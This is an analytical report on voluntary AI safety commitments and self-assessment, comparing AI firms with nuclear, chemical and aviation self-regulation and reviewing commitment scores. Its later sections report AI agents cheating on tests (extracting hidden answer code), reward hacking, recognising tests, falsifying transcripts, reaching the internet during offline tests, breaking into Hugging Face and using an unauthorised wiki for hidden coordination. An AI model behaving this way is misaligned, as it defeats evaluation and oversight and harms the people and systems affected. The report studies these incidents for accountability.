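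INPO keeps its reports from the public to encourage candour. It originally sent them to the whole industry, but Rees found that inspectors were softening their wording because chief executives worried about the consequences. INPO therefore began sending each report only to the plant's owner. It still meets the regulator four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The public has to trust INPO and the regulator, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

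Taylor and Wolak found no major accident at an American nuclear plant in the three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They also cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that unplanned shutdowns became less likely after the accident, especially at the plants that had been worst before. It is less certain how much of this safety record was due to INPO, because all the utilities took part, leaving no comparison group, and the government changed its own oversight in the same years. Over time, stronger companies also took over many plants, and state regulators began to reward reliable operation.

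Taylor and Wolak add that nuclear companies traditionally had little to gain from running an unsafe plant, because regulators set the price of electricity to cover a utility's reasonable costs. That protection weakened when plants began to sell into wholesale markets. A nuclear plant's running costs were about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual price was $50 to $60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. An hour of operation at that price earned at least 65 times the normal margin, which gave companies a strong incentive to postpone a safety shutdown.

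### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry had a similar reason to regulate itself. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

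The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outside party had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

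King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so they weighted each one by the inverse of its reporting threshold, the smallest accidental spill that companies must legally report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

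They then had to compare factories of different sizes making different products. For each type of product and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would be expected to emit:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for the factory's size and sector*

A positive score means a factory is dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured whether the company's score improved from one year to the next.

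Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier at the start than others in their sectors, as adverse selection predicts. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time. But this is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than their competitors.

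The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. The programme may have made campaigners and officials pay more attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Accidents are also too rare to show up in the study's annual emissions data, which limits the comparison with AI, where the main worry is rare catastrophes.

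Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), published six years before the study, identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care and called for a different regulatory approach. The industry eventually changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative responded to the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included outside verification.

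### The Boeing 737 MAX

The state was much more involved in aviation than it is in frontier AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers. But under a programme mandated by Congress, it delegates part of the certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained in its coverage of the Boeing crashes. Some Boeing employees therefore checked the company's designs on the government's behalf.

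The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

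Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treated that as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. Democratic staff, who wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they considered captured by Boeing.

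Part of the problem was that the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work had conflicts of interest, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called inherent in preliminary findings published in March 2020. Business Jet Traveler reported that, as one consequence, an employee in this role who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 did not pass them to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

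An international panel of aviation authorities was less critical of delegation itself. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that with adequate FAA involvement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The FAA's involvement in the 737 MAX was inadequate. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they did not know enough about the software. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees authorized to approve design changes for the FAA.

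The panel's finding is the more useful of the two for AI. It means a company can safely do much of the assessment itself if someone with authority understands the product well enough to challenge the result. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification, but that was little use to officials who did not understand what they were approving.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The three cases suggest five conditions under which self-assessment is more likely to work.

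| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes: an accident could close every plant | Partly: the public blamed the whole industry | Not a factor: one company dealt with one regulator |
| Competent outsiders inspect | Yes: peers from other utilities, every two years | No: companies rated themselves | Too little: the FAA had too few specialists |
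| A bad result costs the firm something | Yes: embarrassment, insurance costs, even managers' jobs | Rarely: the association had expelled nobody | Possible, but officials missed the problem |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, and INPO alerts it | Not to enforce the codes | Yes, but it relied too much on Boeing |
| Outsiders can measure results | Partly: shutdowns are visible, grades are secret | Yes: emissions data are public | Not in time: the crashes revealed the flaw |

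With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each condition contributed. INPO had nearly all of them and might have failed if any one had been missing. Still, frontier AI under the Seoul commitments looks more like Responsible Care than INPO.

Developers share some risk because if one company's model caused a disaster, the public might blame the whole industry and governments might restrict every developer. But Taylor and Wolak argue that the financial industry lacks the nuclear industry's fear of closure because politicians consider finance essential. Governments that see AI as essential to their economies or defence may be equally reluctant to shut it down. An AI company can also win customers from a rival that has had an accident, which a nuclear utility with a regional monopoly could not easily do.

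It may take a disaster for companies to recognise that an accident at one can harm them all. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The chemical industry started Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. AI companies, to their credit, published their frameworks before any catastrophe, but this also means that no such event has yet forced them to accept one another's inspectors. Wildeford doubts that AI can safely follow the usual pattern of adopting safeguards after a disaster. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam-safety law, but the worst AI accidents might leave little opportunity to learn from them.

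The small number of leading developers should make cooperation easier. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, fewer than the 26 utilities in INPO. But INPO's inspectors visited fixed sites with a few well-known reactor designs. The oil spill commission warned that INPO's methods would be harder to apply to offshore drilling, where the technology keeps changing and companies do not want competitors to see confidential information. Both difficulties are probably greater in AI, where an inspector from a rival company might learn how to train a better model. Competition law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it limits how far an industry association can punish its members.

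Outside testers of frontier AI have much less access than INPO's teams. OpenAI decides when a release warrants external evaluation, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of a Risk Report. Neither is a regular inspection that every company must accept and whose results its competitors will see. An industry-funded body could carry out such inspections, much as FINRA oversees American stockbrokers.

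Penalties are also weak. The Seoul commitments contain none, and a company that assesses its model badly does not automatically pay higher insurance premiums or have to explain itself to rival chief executives. It may get bad publicity if someone finds out. Wildeford thinks this threat can influence companies as long as governments and the public keep paying attention. The chemical industry also faced public pressure, but its members improved no faster than other firms.

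Frontier AI companies also face little government regulation so far. An American company needs a federal licence to operate a nuclear reactor but not to train a frontier model, although laws in California and the European Union have begun to make some of the companies' promises enforceable. The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when government leaves oversight to industry. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks had misjudged the danger of their mortgage investments. The same year, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste that electric utilities had been managing under their own voluntary plan.

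The lack of comparable data may be the hardest problem to fix. King and Lenox could show the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required every large factory, member or not, to report its emissions in the same form to the Toxic Release Inventory. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish a lot in their system cards, but each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and findings such as "low" misalignment risk have no common unit. Researchers therefore have no equivalent inventory for checking whether AI companies with safety frameworks have become safer faster than those without.

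## How far do the companies' commitments bind them, and are they kept?

Nobody collects comparable data on how safe AI companies are, so researchers have mostly checked whether the companies kept their promises, which is easier to see. The answer depends partly on the wording. A company breaks a promise if it fails to do something it clearly undertook to do, but a vague promise is almost impossible to break because it fits nearly anything the company might do.

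Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) both broke a promise they made at Seoul. They had promised to publish a safety framework by a specific date, so anyone could check whether they did, and neither published one in time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still recommended in July 2026 that both companies publish one.

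Meta's record on child safety shows how hard it is to judge whether a company has kept a vague commitment. In 2023 Meta and other companies told the White House that they were committed to "protecting children". Meta works with two child-protection organisations, but it also encrypts messages in a way that prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) gave Meta credit for the partnerships because the commitment did not specify what protecting children required. Under the same wording, a reader who gave more weight to the encryption could have judged the commitment broken.

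### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

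The July text covered only models more powerful overall than those already available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the frontier might never build such a model, so most later signatories would have had few obligations under this wording. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by 31 December 2024.

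| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models internally and with outside experts for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft and insider leaks | 23% |
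| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Content provenance | Help people recognise audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate workers and citizens | 35% |

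Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They used only what the companies had published, not leaks or news reports, so each company could raise its score by disclosing more.

A zero therefore means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and it does not prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it never described that security publicly.

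The point matters most for model-weight security, which had the lowest average. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives that average as 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Those figures include a zero for Palantir, a data-analysis company, but it has full marks in the paper's detailed scores. Using the detailed score raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret, but at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure was safe.

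Overall, the companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. All six signed in the first round, and they include the largest AI developers, which tend to publish the most, so the gap doesn't show that joining the association made anyone more careful.

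Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks for content provenance, but eight of the 16 made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, but this also helps advertise them. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Only those two did red-teaming that covered every danger named in the commitment. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

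So the companies did best on promises that required little of them or matched what they would have done anyway. Keeping such a promise is not evidence that it changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues similarly ask for reports that would show whether companies acted differently because of their commitments.

Companies also judged themselves generously. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this, because the commitment was about sharing more than was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, but did not specify whether the bounty covered its AI systems.

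These scores cover 2023 and 2024, before most companies had published a framework. Amazon, which met one of the three security indicators in 2024, later described its protections for model weights over nearly three pages of its framework, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI and Naver gave no details in theirs. The Future of Life Institute decided in 2026 that it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether most signatories have kept this promise.

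### What the frameworks require

The safety frameworks are much longer than the three pages of White House commitments, but they also leave companies a lot of freedom. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026).

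The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The other seven scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18%. The median was 18%, far below the 54% that a framework combining the best existing clauses would score.

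Governance has the widest gap. The median company scores 20%, while combining the best clauses from all the companies would score 75%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long employed risk officers and internal auditors, and AI companies could copy them. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and that seven of the twelve companies made no provision for internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best clauses together score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues think the industry may not yet have the methods to do better.

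Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for instance, was the only company with a formal management committee for AI risk. The leading developers might learn from these companies. But a company with less capable models may also be able to promise more because it is less likely to have to act on its promises.

Wording matters most in commitments to halt, because those would be the most expensive to keep. Stelling and colleagues scored how firm these commitments were, and the highest score was 50%, reached by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

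xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could keep a dangerous system running without contradicting this sentence, because it had said only that it might shut the system down, and it would decide for itself which risks were justifiable. Meta commits itself more clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model could already do the same damage, Meta's model might not count. OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" is firmer still, though the Astra case showed how hard it can be to establish when it applies. The study scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company removed its promise to pause on its own.

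Few of the frameworks contain numbers that an outsider could use. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept, and every company scored below 25%. A complete tolerance states how bad a harm would be and the highest probability of it that the company will accept. One of their examples is a chance of less than 1% per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Some companies described the harm. Meta's description was the fullest, listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, while OpenAI and xAI gave figures. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. No company gave a probability, so nobody can show that a company has accepted more risk than it said it would.

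None of the twelve companies committed to a numerical standard for safeguards either, such as releasing a model only if fewer than 1% of attempts to get round its refusals succeed. When OpenAI reported that Astra had refused 91.5% of the requests in its test, readers had no promised figure to compare that with.

The frameworks are even weaker on models that might escape human control. The median score for measures against this was 6%, because companies mostly described research they planned to do. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to the most advanced level of the problem. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the company will be ready, though it may be an honest account of the science.

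Nine of the twelve companies also scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified. OpenAI had promised to do this. In the first version of its framework, it set up a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Whether this flexibility is a fault depends on what a framework is for. A company still learning to manage new risks needs to be able to change its methods, and rigid rules could push it towards the wrong ones. But regulators and the public need to know in advance what the company will do, so that they can object if it does something else. Stelling and colleagues concluded that current frameworks serve the first need better, although lawmakers are beginning to rely on them for the second.

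### Commitments that weakened between versions

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it had dropped that commitment and wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases with "we may notify".

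Between those two versions, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally report its test results. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its results. xAI could reply that the framework was still a draft. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the capability thresholds from the final version the following month, so critics can accuse it of exceeding thresholds in a draft but not of breaking its official policy.

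Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. For the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from "historical rates". The new wording is harder for outsiders to check, because they could at least try to measure a doubling from a fixed period but may disagree about what counts as substantial.

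Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to know who was responsible. It changed version 2.0's statement that a safety case "will be updated" to say that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 also added a provision allowing the company to justify releasing a model on the ground that it added little to the risk from competitors' models. Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.1.

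Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either became less careful. Each may instead have corrected a badly chosen threshold, or simplified the public text while keeping stricter rules internally. When Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026, it published long explanations, so readers could judge its reasons even though they could not hold it to the old promise.

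### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than written policies. The summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, incidents, whistleblowing rules and lobbying. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or the release of Astra. It also sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

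Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
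|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

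No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of top executives.

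*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+. Small changes like OpenAI's mean little, since OpenAI's average was 2.28 and a C+ corresponds to 2.3. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so not every change in a grade reflects a change in the company.

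The index and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks as the best. The institute's own reviewers graded the frameworks for the index, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI had gathered, so this agreement does not fully confirm SaferAI's results.

### Objections to the scores

All three projects depend on judgement. Even with yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. SaferAI's researchers chose their own weights and had to distinguish a "partially addressed" criterion, worth 25%, from a "moderately addressed" one, worth 50%. They acknowledge that reasonable people might score a passage differently, so they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores to let critics dispute them. The Future of Life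 Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which makes its results harder to challenge.

The institute may also not be neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing support this criticism, because a company can be careful and open without meeting either. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

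Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework, since it made the same promise at Seoul as companies with closed models.

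Another complaint is that SaferAI borrowed its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. An airline can estimate the risk of engine failure from past failures, but an AI company has no such record for a disaster that has never happened. Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose a demanding standard, because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is therefore fairer to compare the 34% score with 54% than with 100%, because the 54% is based entirely on clauses that AI companies have already written, although no company has tried to carry out all of them at once.

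The hardest problem is that a company may behave better or worse than its written framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues accept this. They check whether a process exists, not whether it works, so they give credit even for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. They defend their method by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly, and add that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with a poor document from a careless company with a good one. Wang and colleagues similarly defend relying on disclosures, arguing that the companies made their promises in public and have often said they support transparency.

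Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that taking part "shows that they care". Participation figures offer only modest support for this. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, but the group changed because xAI dropped out in 2026.

Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In late 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models' behavior on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon,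 was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, so a single grade for the company or its framework would hide that difference.

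## Can a company's own test results be trusted?

Testing the models avoids the problem of vague documents, but a company's test results can mislead in other ways. A test may mismeasure what a model can do, the company may run or publish only some of the tests that matter, or something may go wrong without anyone at the company noticing. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI, whose agents caused the best-documented incidents and which let outsiders examine part of what happened.

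### Three answers from one test

METR measures a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures, showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

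In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, performed on software tasks. It caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the cheating attempts.

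| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

How a tester scores cheating can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which suggests a horizon shorter than 30 hours, and 70% if it counts as success, which suggests a longer one. If the tester discards the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, which suggests a horizon of about 30 hours but on much less evidence. In METR's case, discarding the attempts left no data for several of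 the most informative long tasks, so the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

Calculations from the same test gave results for Sol as different as 11.3 hours and 270 hours, which support different conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the higher one is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A company could quote the lower figure to reassure a regulator or the higher one to impress investors.

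None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The best choice also depends on which danger the test is meant to assess. Cheating is no evidence that a model could replace a researcher, but finding a hole in the test is evidence that it might be able to get round its developer's controls.

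METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so even this outside assessment depended partly on the company's own results.

### When the model knows it is a test

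METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Better scoring can't solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that publishing more information does not fix this. He compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer keeps COMPAS secret for commercial reasons, but the program is simple enough that an expert could assess it if the developer disclosed how it works. Rost thinks even full access to a frontier model's parameters and training logs would not be enough to assess it if the model adjusts its behavior when it detects a test. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of six cases.

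METR was more optimistic about Sol. It noted that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring use of the model inside the company and with not training the model on its written reasoning. Such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions there.

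But METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes good results hard to interpret. Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, but it was also harder to monitor. It may be better behaved, though the tests alone cannot rule out that it has learned to avoid detection.

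The tests can also be faulty. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked that way, so a perfect score would be a sign of cheating. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests that the security company Irregular had meant to keep offline. A model with internet access may be able to look up the answer, and then its score would not measure its own skill.

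After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). All the falsifications they found were small and obvious, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

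They also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. This seriously limits the best outside investigation of an AI incident so far, and a company that uses its own models to review test records faces the same limit.

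### What the company chooses to test and publish

A company can mislead outsiders with accurate numbers, for instance by stopping a test early. If OpenAI had ended Astra's 29-hour browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure, and readers could not have known that five more hours would have changed the result.

The company can also choose the questions. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate (26 June to 13 July) and agreed with them on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The agreement left out most questions about OpenAI's own performance, including how well its safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated the incident. It also left out whether the agents' behavior was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI discussed some of the excluded questions in its own technical report, published on the same day, 26 August,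 but the outside investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims.

The findings of an outside review also depend on which evidence the company provides. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 more, selected by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. OpenAI invited them back twice to improve the data, so there is little reason to think it chose the first set to mislead them. But if they had stopped after the two days originally planned, neither they nor their readers would have known how much the larger set would change the report.

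OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it had a legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about Sol that depended on such information. In both cases, the outsiders reported that OpenAI had not used this power to change an important conclusion, apart from redactions that they marked in the text. One redaction removed details of how the main model in the break-in had been trained and used. METR told readers not to treat its assessment of Sol as formal oversight.

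AI companies sometimes disclose information late. xAI did not publish a model card for Grok 4 when it should have, and in 2026 OpenAI delayed telling the public that its agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September, after a news report, and said that such incidents required more transparency.

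Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI had published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework by 17 September. An Australian official cited press reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. This commits OpenAI to deadlines, although the company appears to decide for itself when an incident is ready.

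On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He alleged that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The higher figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that Bonta also alleged OpenAI had refused to give investigators details of the "full universe of incidents" it knew about.

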